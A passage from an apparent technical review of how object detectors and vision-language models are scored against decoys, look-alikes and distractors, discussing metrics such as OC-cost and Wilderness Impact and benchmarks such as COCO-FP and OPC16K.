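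Otani and colleagues chose *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.6 because OC-cost with these values agreed best with people's judgements of which of two detectors had done better on an image. It agreed with the annotators on 81% of 772 images, against 70% for mAP computed on each image. With *β* = 0.3 the agreement was only 58%. They chose the values using the same images, so OC-cost's advantage over mAP may be smaller elsewhere.

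The biggest practical difference from mAP appears when engineers use the measure to tune a detector. Otani and colleagues tuned the settings that filter the output of a detector called VFNet twice, once for each measure:

| Settings chosen for | mAP (higher is better) | OC-cost (lower is better) | Boxes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.44 | 0.54 | As many as possible in most images |
| OC-cost | 0.37 | 0.26 | Close to the number of labelled objects |

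Tuning for mAP favoured large numbers of low-confidence boxes, as the way AP is calculated would suggest. OC-cost gives each unmatched box a penalty of 0.6, regardless of its confidence. This discourages excess boxes, but it also means that OC-cost penalises a confident false positive no more than a low-confidence one.

OC-cost can even favour a detector that responds only to a decoy. Suppose a person and a mannequin stand side by side, filling boxes of equal size that touch but don't overlap, and only the person has a label. At the settings above, the costs are:

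- 0.60 if the detector reports nothing.
- 0.31 if it boxes both, with a confidence of 0.90 for the person and 0.95 for the mannequin.
- 0.26 if it boxes only the mannequin, with a confidence of 0.95.

In the last case, the program matches the mannequin's box to the person and treats it as a correct label in the wrong place. The detector has missed the person, yet it scores better than one that found the person and was also fooled by the mannequin. The same formula would match a box labelled "person" with a confidence above 0.6 to an otherwise unmatched person anywhere in the image. OC-cost is therefore a poor choice for detecting this kind of error, though it discourages surplus boxes.

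Otani and colleagues acknowledge that OC-cost assumes the labels are correct. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same approach to compare two sets of annotations without treating either as error-free. This could show where annotators disagree about look-alikes before anyone uses the labels to score a detector.

### How much confidence goes to false positives

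Two detectors can make the same number of errors but with different levels of confidence. *Seeing without Looking* (Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar, 2019) added up the confidence that Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN placed on correct boxes and on several types of error in COCO's validation images. Both detectors placed most of their total confidence on false positives.

Most of their confident boxes could still have been correct. If a detector gives 90 correct boxes a confidence of 0.9 each and 1,000 boxes on clutter a confidence of 0.1 each, the total confidence is 81 for the correct boxes and 100 for the clutter. Most of the confidence is on clutter, but a threshold of 0.5 would remove every clutter box. Ten decoys with a confidence of 0.98 each would add only 9.8 to the total, even though they would rank above every correct box.

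Pato and colleagues also showed how much AP depends on how the boxes are ranked by confidence. When they used the correct answers to reassign the confidences of Cascade R-CNN's boxes, without moving or relabelling any, its mAP rose from 42.1 to 55.8. They then trained a model to adjust each box's confidence based on the other boxes in the image. Without access to the correct answers, this model raised mAP by 0.5 to 1 point. It can lower the confidence of a detection that is out of place, such as a banana on a clock face. It would probably help less with a mannequin detected as a person on a shopping street, where people are common.

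Calibration error measures how far a detector's confidence is from the share of its boxes that are correct. The usual version, expected calibration error, groups boxes by confidence and finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each group. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each group. If a group of 100 boxes has an average confidence of 0.9 and 70 are correct, its gap is 0.2.

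Adeniji and colleagues found that their two malaria detectors were underconfident, with calibration errors of 0.157 and 0.119. A correction based on each box's confidence, position and size reduced the error for one detector's parasite boxes from 0.123 to 0.023. This would make it easier to choose a confidence threshold, since a box scored at 0.8 would be right about 80% of the time.

A well-calibrated detector can still be most confident about decoys. Suppose it gives ten decoys a confidence of 0.98 and 90 targets 0.91. If boxes are grouped into confidence ranges 0.1 wide, all 100 fall into the same group. Their average confidence is 0.917 and 90% are right, so the calibration error is only 0.017. Narrower ranges would separate the decoys in this example, but the calibration error still wouldn't show which objects the wrong boxes were on.

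### Why decoys need labels

Each of these measures uses some information about confidence and location, but none can name an unlabelled object.

| Measure | Confidence | Location | Identity of the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Ranking only | Overlap with labelled objects | Only its class, if labelled |
| LRP | Threshold only | Tightness of correct boxes | No |
| PDQ | Class probabilities of matched boxes | Pixels covered by matched boxes | No |
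| OC-cost | Confidence of matched boxes | Distance from the matched object | Only its class, if labelled and matched |
| False positives per image | Threshold only | Whether the box matched | No |
| Calibration error | Full value | Whether the box matched | No |
| Pato and colleagues' totals | Full value | Overlap with labelled objects | Only its class, if labelled |

This is because all of them compare only the detector's output with the annotators' labels. If two false boxes have the same confidence and the same overlap with every labelled object, they receive the same score, even if one is on a mannequin and the other on a bush. The measures can penalise a box on an unlabelled decoy, as TIDE does in the ten-decoy example, but the 0.09 would be the same if the ten boxes were on bushes instead. If the test images contain no decoys, the detector is never tested on them. A measure can therefore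 identify errors on decoys only if the test set contains decoys and someone has labelled them.

An engineer can keep a separate list of labelled decoys and count how many of them the detector reports as targets, without changing the detector's main score. Braun and colleagues could trace false positives to posters and reflections because their annotators had labelled both.

In the malaria study, Adeniji and colleagues used such labels to test their suspicion that detectors were mistaking white blood cells for young parasites, which are also small, round and purple. They scored one detector with labels for parasites only and the other with labels for parasites and white blood cells. TIDE classed 95.1% of the first detector's false positives as background errors and 95.3% of the second's. Only the second result can rule out confusion with white blood cells, because in the first, a box on an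 unlabelled cell would also count as background. In the second, a box that closely fitted a labelled cell would have counted as a classification error, and there were none. About 80% of both detectors' false positives were also more than 300 pixels from the nearest white blood cell, in images 2,048 pixels wide.

Adeniji and colleagues blame stain debris instead, and possibly young parasites that the annotators missed. Both explanations are plausible, but the study couldn't test them in the same way because neither the debris nor the missed parasites were labeled. The difference matters to a clinic because a box on debris is a false alarm, while a box on an overlooked parasite is correct.

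Labelling decoys may be unnecessary, because an engineer can look at the most confident false positives and see what they are on. When Bolya and colleagues inspected COCO errors by hand, they found mannequins, action figures, cat sculptures and reflections that they had not labelled beforehand. In the ten-decoy example, an engineer would find all ten decoys in the first ten boxes. Inspection can also reveal look-alikes that nobody thought to label.

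But inspection covers only a small part of the output. Theodoridis and colleagues note that detectors often return more than 100,000 boxes on COCO's validation images, too many to check by hand. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.5, the 100 most confident false boxes would be only about 0.5% of the false boxes from Hall and colleagues' Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt. A decoy with a confidence of 0.6 could rank well below those 100 and still affect a system that uses the 0.5 threshold.

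Inspecting false positives also doesn't give an error rate. If a detector mistakes ten mannequins for people, the test set might contain only those ten mannequins or a thousand. Someone has to count the mannequins that the detector correctly ignored, which means labelling them too. Inspection is a good way to find out which look-alikes need labels, but engineers still need those labels to compare detectors or estimate how often a decoy will work.

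## Tests on images that contain no target

On a photograph that contains no target, every box a detector reports is wrong. Engineers can count these errors without labelling each decoy, and if they know what the photograph shows, they can usually tell which object caused the error. But most benchmarks contain few such photographs. COCO's images, for example, usually contain several labelled objects.

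### Unknown objects reported as known ones

In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) proposed what they describe as the first open-set test for object detectors, meaning one that includes objects from classes the detector was not trained to detect and should ignore. In their examples, two detectors trained to detect only PASCAL VOC's 20 classes processed photographs containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which are VOC classes. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would not remove either of Faster R-CNN's errors.

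Dhamija and colleagues expect such errors. A detector can learn to ignore grass, trees and sky because they appear in its training images, but no training set can include every other kind of object in the world. In their view, PASCAL VOC and COCO do too little to test whether detectors reject unknown objects, so results on them overestimate how well detectors work in the real world.

Detectors have some ways to reject unknown objects. Faster R-CNN divides its probability between the known classes and an extra background class, so an unknown object should ideally count as background. But evaluations use each class's probability separately and ignore whether the background probability is higher, because it can be higher even for objects that the detector knows. RetinaNet scores each class independently and should give an unknown object a low score for all of them, but its design doesn't guarantee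 this for objects unlike any in its training images. YOLO detectors also estimate whether a region contains any known object, but Dhamija and colleagues report that this estimate is high for many unknown objects too.

They also proposed a measure, Wilderness Impact (WI), which compares a detector's precision before and after researchers add unknown objects to the test. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) gives the formula as

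WI = (precision on the original test / precision with unknown objects added) − 1.

Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes on ordinary test images and 80 of them are correct. If it reports another 25 boxes on added images that contain no targets, its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and WI is 0.25, which is the 25 extra boxes divided by the original 100.

WI therefore depends on how many images researchers add. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) combines VOC's 2007 test images with 4,952 COCO images that contain no VOC class. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) combines 5,000 VOC images with 2,500 to 20,000 such COCO images. If a detector drew false boxes at a constant rate, its WI would be eight times as high on the largest mix as on the smallest, so researchers can only compare WI scores from the same mix.

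WI also depends on the confidence threshold, as *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) therefore measures WI at a recall of 0.8, so that every detector finds the same share of the known objects and none can get a low WI by rejecting most of its targets. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* also objects that WI ignores known objects that a detector mistakes for unknown ones. This is a fair criticism of WI as an overall score, but it matters less for decoys, where the main concern is that the detector reports a non-target as a target.

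### Searches in which targets are rare

In some uses, almost none of the images contain a target. *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images* (2018) describes a drone survey of a game reserve that had about 3,000 large animals, yet most of the images contained none. Surveying a larger area also captures more tree trunks and dirt mounds that look like animals from above.

*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023) reports on a real search for a missing person, in which researchers ran two detectors on 18,759 images. One reported people in 1,522 images at a threshold of 50%, and the other in 1,377 at a threshold of 60%. The researchers reviewed all of these by hand and passed four to the search teams. The detectors frequently labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and routinely missed members of the search team in the images.

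A benchmark full of targets can make such a detector look precise. Suppose a detector finds 90% of targets and draws one false box on 8% of images, about the rate at which the first detector reported people in the search. On a benchmark of 1,000 images with one target each, it would draw 900 correct boxes and 80 false ones, a precision of 0.92. In a search of 10,000 images, only ten of which contain a target, it would draw nine correct boxes and 800 false ones, a precision of about 0.01, although it would find targets and draw false boxes at the same rates.

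This calculation assumes that the false-box rate will be the same in use as on the benchmark, but it may differ. Benchmark photographs of busy streets and living rooms contain few dirt mounds. To estimate the rate in use, engineers need target-free images from places like those where the detector will work.

### Adding look-alikes to COCO

COCO-FP, the dataset by Liu and colleagues, adds target-free photographs to an ordinary benchmark and keeps AP as the score. The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories by what each picture mainly shows. Liu and colleagues selected them in four steps:

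1. They removed categories that overlap with COCO's classes. Some were exact matches, such as bananas, and some were subtypes, such as ducks, which COCO counts as birds. Others were debatable, such as compasses, which resemble clocks. About 600 categories remained.
2. They ran Co-DETR, a detector trained on COCO, on 50 random images from each category and dropped the categories in which it reported few or no boxes.
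3. They ran Co-DETR on all the remaining images and kept those with a box above a confidence of 0.3. They then checked each image by hand and removed any that contained a COCO object or more than one object.
4. They kept at most 100 images per category, choosing those with the highest confidence. If Co-DETR mistook several categories for the same COCO class, they kept only those with the most errors. Koalas, sea lions and dugongs all passed for bears, for example, and only the dugongs stayed.

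This left 3,772 images in 50 categories, which Liu and colleagues added to COCO's 5,000 validation images. The added images contain no targets, so they can't change a detector's recall. Any fall in AP must come from false boxes that rank above correct ones, not from missed targets. These are some of the results:

| Detector | AP50 on COCO | AP50 on COCO-FP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |
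| YOLOX-X | 69.0 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv5-X | 68.9 | 64.2 | 4.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |

Every detector Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on COCO-FP than on COCO, and some changed rank. YOLOX-X was 0.1 points ahead of YOLOv5-X on COCO but 2.6 points behind it on COCO-FP. Someone choosing between the two by COCO score alone would have no reason to expect such a difference.

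Liu and colleagues note that two-stage detectors such as Cascade R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, lost fewer points than most. Many of the detectors also differ in image resolution and training time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. But Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS used the same image resolution and backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features), and they lost 3.1, 4.0 and 5.3 points respectively. The rest of the design probably explains at least part of that difference.

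False detections with confidence above 0.3 caused about four fifths of YOLOv9-E's drop in mAP on COCO-FP. The model scored 55.6 on COCO alone and 50.2 on COCO-FP, but its COCO-FP score rose to 54.5 when Liu and colleagues discarded those detections from the added images. A product with a confidence threshold of 0.3 would have reported all of these false detections.

AP reflects errors on look-alikes if the test set contains enough of them, and in COCO-FP they make up 43% of the images. The original COCO images revealed little of the problem mainly because they rarely provoked these errors. If Liu and colleagues had added only a few look-alikes, averaging would still have hidden the problem. They report AP rather than the share of the 3,772 images on which each detector raised a false alarm. That share would be more useful to someone installing a fire detector.

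The images added in COCO-FP were all chosen because Co-DETR produced false positives on them, so the benchmark can't show how often detectors make such errors on ordinary photographs. It also leaves out images that would cause false positives only in other detectors. Co-DETR lost fewer points than YOLOv9-E or RT-DETR, even though this selection might be expected to put it at a disadvantage. DINO, which uses the same backbone as Co-DETR, lost only 2.8 points. Liu and colleagues are probably right that the problem is common to all these detectors, but selecting images with several detectors would give a fairer ranking.

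It is also hard to be sure that an image contains no target. *DASH* (2025) looks for objects that vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, wrongly report as present. Its automatic pipeline uses an object detector to check that each object is absent. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 5.2% of the images contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the errors came from a few categories, such as pots and taps, which the detector missed even though they were in plain view. These errors show why it was reasonable for Liu and colleagues to check every image by hand.

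### Naming the look-alikes

Some newer detectors take a list of class names as text and look for those objects. Liu and colleagues added all 50 look-alike categories to the list, so that a detector could label a dugong correctly instead of calling it a bear. This raised AP50 on COCO-FP only from 57.4 to 58.1 for a version of YOLO-World not trained on COCO.

The longer list had mixed effects on Grounding DINO-T, another detector not trained on COCO. With the usual list, its AP50 was 64.4 on COCO and 60.3 on COCO-FP, so the look-alikes lowered its score by 4.1 points. With the longer list, the scores were 61.4 and 60.2. That reduced the drop to 1.2 points, but the score on ordinary images was 3 points lower than with the usual list. Liu and colleagues caution that Grounding DINO may behave anomalously with the extra names, so this result may be weak evidence about the approach in general.

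*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* also finds that models of this kind often misclassify objects that aren't on their list, and that adding more and more classes worsens their performance. Even if longer lists worked, engineers would have to know in advance what the detector might confuse with a target, including decoys whose makers have no reason to disclose them.

### What scores for camouflage measure

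Benchmarks for camouflaged objects test models on images without targets even less than COCO does, because every image that counts towards the usual scores contains a target, such as an insect on bark. The three standard benchmarks are CAMO (1,250 camouflaged images), NC4K (4,121) and COD10K (5,066). COD10K also includes images without camouflaged objects, but researchers leave these out of training and evaluation.

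Models for this task usually return a map instead of a box. Each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the hidden object, and researchers compare the map with a mask that annotators have drawn around the target. They commonly report four scores:

- Mean absolute error is the average difference between the map and the mask over all pixels, so lower is better.
- The weighted F-measure combines precision and recall over pixels, but gives some wrong pixels more weight than others depending on where they are.
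- The S-measure compares the structure of the map and the mask, both for the object as a whole and in four regions that meet at its centre.
- The E-measure combines a pixel-by-pixel comparison with averages over the whole image.

These scores measure how well a model traces a target, but they are a poor guide to whether it would report one in an empty scene. The F-measure depends on recall, which can't be calculated without a target. Mean absolute error can be calculated without one, but it penalizes false detections very lightly. If a model marked a patch covering 2% of an empty scene with full confidence, its error would be 0.02, which would be a very good score on a camouflaged image.

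Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context-measure* that the existing scores also do not account for how hard each part of the target is to see. A map that marks only the conspicuous half of an octopus can score the same as one that marks only the well-hidden half. Their measure gives more weight to pixels that blend in. To find these, a program rebuilds the target from patches of its surroundings and compares the colours of the rebuilt and real versions. A pixel whose colour matches perfectly counts twice as much as one that stands out completely. Context-measure then combines how closely the marked pixels relate to the target with how much of the target the map covers. Marked pixels just outside the target receive more credit than distant ones.

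To test Context-measure, Wang and colleagues had 15 people rank 750 maps in groups of three, setting aside a fifth of the maps to choose the measure's settings. Context-measure's disagreement with the human rankings (one minus the rank correlation) was 3.25%, compared with 5.50% for the weighted F-measure, which came second, and 18.00% for the E-measure. In another test, they scored good maps against masks from unrelated images. On COD10K, the E-measure scored the wrong mask higher than the right one in 3.46% of cases, compared with 0.02% for Context-measure. A measure that can't reliably tell these masks apart is a poor way to detect that a model has marked the wrong place.

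Context-measure changes the ranking of models only slightly. When Wang and colleagues compared 40 models on CAMO, COD10K and NC4K, 5.6% of pairs of models changed order on average. Context-measure also doesn't solve the problem of empty scenes, because its formula uses the shape of the target to calculate how strongly nearby pixels are related.

### Scenes without a camouflaged object

*Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPC16K, a benchmark that includes images without a camouflaged object. Its 8,210 test images consist of 5,210 with a camouflaged object, 1,000 with only background and 2,000 with an object in plain view. An earlier dataset, USC12K, also had 3,000 images of objects in plain view, but 1,754 of them came from categories that are rare in camouflage benchmarks. A model could therefore have learned to reject images by category, such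 as furniture, without learning anything about camouflage. Chen and colleagues made this shortcut harder by matching the kinds of object in the camouflaged and plain-view images. To do this, they had to collect extra images of snakes and insects from specialist datasets.

The first test used three published models as released and measured how often they reported a camouflaged object in an image that had none. This false positive rate averaged 97.4% for RUN, 97.7% for CamoDiffusion and 49.3% for USCNet. Each figure is the mean of the model's rates on background images and on images with a plainly visible object.

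One objection is that most such models never had a way to answer "nothing here". Their training images always contained a camouflaged object, so they learned to locate it without learning to judge whether one was present. Their failures on images with no target may therefore reflect their training more than their capabilities. Chen and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they also retrained the models on OPC16K and let them choose between a camouflaged object, a plainly visible object and background.

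| Model | Background images: as released → retrained | Plainly visible objects: as released → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| RUN | 94.8% → 7.6% | 100% → 21.8% |
| CamoDiffusion | 95.3% → 8.4% | 100% → 18.2% |
| USCNet | 20.2% → 17.9% | 78.4% → 32.1% |

The objection is largely right about the cause. RUN's rate of false detections on background images fell by more than nine tenths once it had suitable training images and a way to report that nothing was there. USCNet improved much less on these images, probably because its designers had already developed it with images that contained no camouflaged object. But knowing the cause doesn't make the released models safer to use. The released RUN would mark a "camouflaged object" in nearly every reconnaissance photograph of an empty field, and its scores on CAMO, COD10K and NC4K would not reveal the problem. Retraining also has a drawback, since the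 retrained RUN failed to recognise that a camouflaged object was present in about one in nine of the images that contained one.

The conventional scores still don't reveal the remaining errors. After retraining, RUN and another model, VSCode, had the same S-measure on camouflaged images, 0.841, and almost the same mean absolute error. But RUN mistook 21.8% of the plainly visible objects for camouflaged ones, while VSCode mistook 9.3% and OPCNet, the model that Chen and colleagues propose, mistook 18.1%. They credit OPCNet with the lowest false positive rate on both kinds of image, but their results support this only for background images.

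The rates on background images are easier to interpret than the averages, because any mark on an empty background is wrong, whoever judges it. If a model marks a frog in plain view, it has found a real frog and is wrong only about whether the frog is camouflaged. A search team would probably welcome the same error if the object were a person. The label is also partly a matter of opinion. *Deep Learning in Concealed Dense Prediction* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether an object counts as concealed, and how well, depends on the observer's experience.

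### Inflatable vehicles

Armies use inflatable vehicles as decoys. Finabel (2025), an organisation of European land forces, quotes US military doctrine under which a decoy may be meant to deceive surveillance devices as well as people. Defense One (2025) describes full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, advertised by the Chinese company JX Gauss, and lists such products among the ways to mislead AI surveillance.

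No published test appears to measure how often automatic recognition mistakes physical decoys such as these for real vehicles. Armed forces, for whom the question isn't new, may have run such tests without releasing the results. Piner and Motes (2021) addressed the question for the US Defense Systems Information Analysis Center after an inquirer asked which camouflage and deception techniques work against AI on the battlefield.

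The open evidence is about related questions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates publicly available detectors on a new set of military images. It warns that models trained on civilian photographs may do poorly on military vehicles, so error rates from COCO-FP may not apply to them. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in which decoys and false signals drew fire from the opposing force's artillery and exposed it to simulated return fire. The exercise shows that the combination can deceive an opposing force, but it does not show whether an image detector would have mistaken the inflatables for real targets without the radio signals.

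The missing numbers matter for deciding how realistic decoys need to be. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic recognition call for "good enough" decoys of medium quality, because perfect ones are expensive. COCO-FP gives this some indirect support, since a detector mistook dugongs for bears, which they don't closely resemble. But Liu and colleagues picked the dugong photographs because they had fooled a detector, so the photographs don't show how often a rough imitation works.

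For an open test, researchers could photograph inflatable and real vehicles separately, in the same places and from the same distances. They would need to report how many of each the detector classified as real at a fixed threshold. If they reported only the decoy results, a detector that missed most real vehicles could appear to be good at rejecting decoys.

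## Clutter and distractors around a target

When a target and a distractor appear in the same image, a detector can find the target, miss it or report the distractor in its place. It is hard to tell what caused an error in an ordinary photograph, because a street with ten mannequins may also be darker or busier than a street with none. Researchers therefore run controlled tests in which they change only the target's surroundings.

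### How a controlled test works

To test how clutter affects a model, a researcher can take an image of a target and make several versions of it, each with different objects added. The versions can vary in how many objects are added, how closely those objects resemble the target and where they are placed. If the model recognises the target alone but not with the added objects, those objects probably caused the failure, unless the editing itself distorted the image.

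A good test also records which object the model picked. Suppose a test has 100 scenes, each with a target and five other objects, one of which is a close look-alike. Two models each score 80%. The first picks the look-alike in all 20 of its errors, while the second picks each of the five objects four times. An attacker could learn from these results to use look-alikes against the first model, but would find no such weakness in the second. Random errors would land on the look-alike 20% of the time, so only a share well above that shows that a model favors it over the other wrong objects.

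The kind of answer determines what the researcher can record. A detector's box shows where the chosen object is, and a classifier's label can match the name of a distractor, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't identify any object.

### Crowding in neural networks

People often fail to recognise a letter at the edge of their vision when other letters are close to it, even though they can read it alone. Psychologists call this crowding, and the neighbouring letters flankers. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, tested whether image-recognition networks have the same weakness. They trained networks on handwritten even digits shown alone, then tested them with other characters beside the digits. Accuracy fell as they added flankers or moved them closer.

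Training with flankers helped only when the test used the same arrangement. Networks trained with a flanker 120 pixels away on each side of the digit did well at that distance. With flankers 240 pixels away, they did worse than on digits with no flankers.

The effect of similarity was less clear. Odd digits did slightly more harm than handwritten characters from other alphabets, which look less like the targets. But letters in decorative typefaces did the most harm, although they looked least like handwritten digits. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the letters' many edges and white pixels. White pixels covered about 40% of each letter image, compared with 20% for the digits. A test of similarity therefore has to keep contrast and detail constant, or the harm done by a bold distractor may seem to come from its resemblance to the target.

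The networks could answer only with an even digit, and none of the flankers was an even digit, so a network could not name a flanker instead of the target. A wrong answer still showed that the flanker had interfered.

In *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019) trained networks on eight letters, then placed those letters and two new ones beside the target as flankers. A single flanker, even one some distance from the target, reduced a small network's accuracy from 97% to 35% or less. DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, lost far less accuracy.

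Accuracy alone does not show whether the networks were reporting the flanker instead of the target, as people sometimes do. To find out, Lonnqvist and colleagues examined the errors of DenseNet-121 and a third network, VGG-16. A network that picked at random among the seven wrong letters would name a given flanker about one time in seven. The networks named the flanker only 0.0125 percentage points more often than any other wrong letter. The flanker made the target harder to recognise, but the networks did not tend to report it in the target's place, perhaps because they blend the features of neighbouring letters.

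This result may not carry over to detectors. The networks were trained on letters at a single position, and the flankers appeared where no training letter had. A detector searches the whole image for targets, so it is more likely to mistake a distractor for one.

### Pasting an elephant into a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, ran a similar test on object detectors. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the scene in small steps, running the detector at each position. In their best-known example, they pasted an elephant into a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and changed a chair's label to couch.

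To measure such changes, Rosenfeld and colleagues matched the detector's boxes on each edited image to its boxes on the original. They counted a position of the pasted object as affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5, with missing boxes counting as zero. Across 29 images, the pasted object affected the result at 20.6% of positions, and at 4.5% when it covered none of the originally detected objects.

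The lower figure is more relevant to distractors, because an object that hides the target causes a different problem from one that competes with it. It is also conservative, because if a scene has ten boxes and one disappears, the average overlap is still about 0.9 and the position doesn't count as affected. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the share without any covering rose to 9%.

A standard benchmark would count the vanished cup as a missed object and the elephant labelled "chair" as a false positive and a miss, but it would not link the cup's disappearance to the elephant. Comparing two outputs for the same scene shows that link and also separates some kinds of error. When the researchers ignored class labels in the matching, the share of affected positions fell from 20.6% to 15.9%, so nearly a quarter of the affected positions had counted as affected only because labels had changed. But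 because the comparison uses the detector's original output as its reference, it also counts changes that correct an earlier mistake.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. One is that a detector uses features from around an object as well as from the object itself. They demonstrated this with a partly visible cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra:

1. When they blanked everything outside the box, the label stayed the same.
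2. When they also blanked everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat".
3. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

Another possible cause is the filter that removes near-duplicate boxes. If the pasted object hides part of a chair and the detector no longer produces the chair's box, a weaker box that the filter would have removed can survive. That box may cause the filter to remove a third, so the change can spread to objects that the pasted one doesn't touch.

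The detector may have failed only because it was unfamiliar with elephants in living rooms. To test this, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects within the same photograph, and similar errors appeared. For example, the detector labeled the foot of a copied cow a "remote" when it was near a television. But the copies still had unnaturally sharp edges, which may have caused some of the errors.

### Searching among coloured shapes

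More recent tests use vision-language models (VLMs). In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed three VLMs images of 2 to 40 coloured shapes. They asked whether a particular combination of colour and shape was present, such as a purple heart.

They measured similarity inside the models rather than by eye. A VLM converts an image into lists of numbers, or vectors. For each combination of colour and shape, the researchers averaged the vectors from images of that object alone and subtracted the average for all objects. They then compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each search image received one score, the similarity between the target and the most similar distractor. The researchers grouped the images by this score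 and correlated it with the accuracy of each group:

| Model | Correlation with the target in the image | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.97 | −0.69 |

Accuracy fell as the hardest distractor became more similar to the target. Similar distractors led the models to miss targets that were present and report targets that were absent.

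These correlations describe group averages, which leave out most of the variation between images. A correlation of −0.97 therefore doesn't mean that similarity explains nearly every error, and it doesn't show how many errors there were.

The number of shapes in a scene may also account for part of the relationship, because each extra shape is another chance of a close match. With six colours and six shapes, ten of the 35 other combinations share either the target's colour or its shape. If distractors are drawn at random from those 35, a scene with two distractors would contain at least one of these close matches about 49% of the time, and a scene with ten about 97% of the time. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary similarity while keeping the number of shapes fixed.

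Accuracy alone would show that similar distractors make the task harder. By separating images with and without the target, Savietto and colleagues also showed that the errors include both missed targets and reports of absent ones. But a yes-or-no answer can't show which shape the model responded to. If it reports a purple heart when the image contains only a purple star and a blue heart, it may have mistaken either shape for the target or combined the colour of one with the shape of the other.

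The yes-or-no format can also hide errors. If the purple heart is present but the model mistakes a purple star for it, its "yes" still counts as correct. Because this mistake produces a "yes", it can't explain the misses. Similar distractors must also have interfered with recognition of the target itself, as the flankers did in the crowding experiments. Asking the models for the position of the purple heart would reveal which errors were cases of mistaken identity.

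### Distractors that suggest another answer

Some VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another record of the objects that influenced their answers. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on 4,050 photographs. The models had to assign the main object in each photograph to one of nine categories, such as bird, fish or vehicle.

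An image editor added one to four objects to each photograph. Aligned objects fitted the right answer, such as a birdcage next to a bird. Conflicting objects suggested another category, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle. Irrelevant objects, such as a television, suggested none of the nine categories. With four added objects, conflicting ones hurt Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's performance the most, while aligned ones hurt it little or not at all. The editor altered both sets in the same way, so the editing itself is unlikely to explain the difference.

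Televisions add clutter without suggesting a wrong answer. Birdcages do more harm than televisions, which suggests that the model is not only affected by the busier scene but sometimes answers with the category associated with the distractor. In one example, it correctly classified a photograph of a ray as "fish", but answered "vehicle" after the editor added a tyre.

In mathematics problems, by contrast, the most harmful additions were irrelevant tables, not conflicting shapes. Bae and colleagues suggest that the tables were unlike anything else in the test. A distractor that conflicts with the answer in one task may be easy to ignore in another.

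The researchers used a language model to pick out the visual features mentioned in the reasoning and assign each to the target or a distractor. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of the features came from distractors, and close to zero when more than half did.

The method itself creates part of this relationship, because the extraction counts category names as features and reasoning that ends in "vehicle" will naturally contain words about vehicles. But accuracy rose when Bae and colleagues blocked the model's final answer from drawing directly on words about the distractors, and fell when they blocked words about the target. The reasoning therefore probably helped cause the errors, though instructing models to rely on the main object raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

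Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested ten models on 506 questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. For each question, they added something to the image that was meaningful but irrelevant, and people checked that the correct answer stayed the same. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy before → after (%) | Right answers that mention the distractor (%) | Wrong answers that mention it (%) |
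|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 → 73.7 | 13.7 | 33.8 |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2 → 69.4 | 21.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8 → 83.6 | 35.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 → 81.0 | 32.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 → 69.2 | 13.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 → 78.1 | 9.1 | 53.4 |

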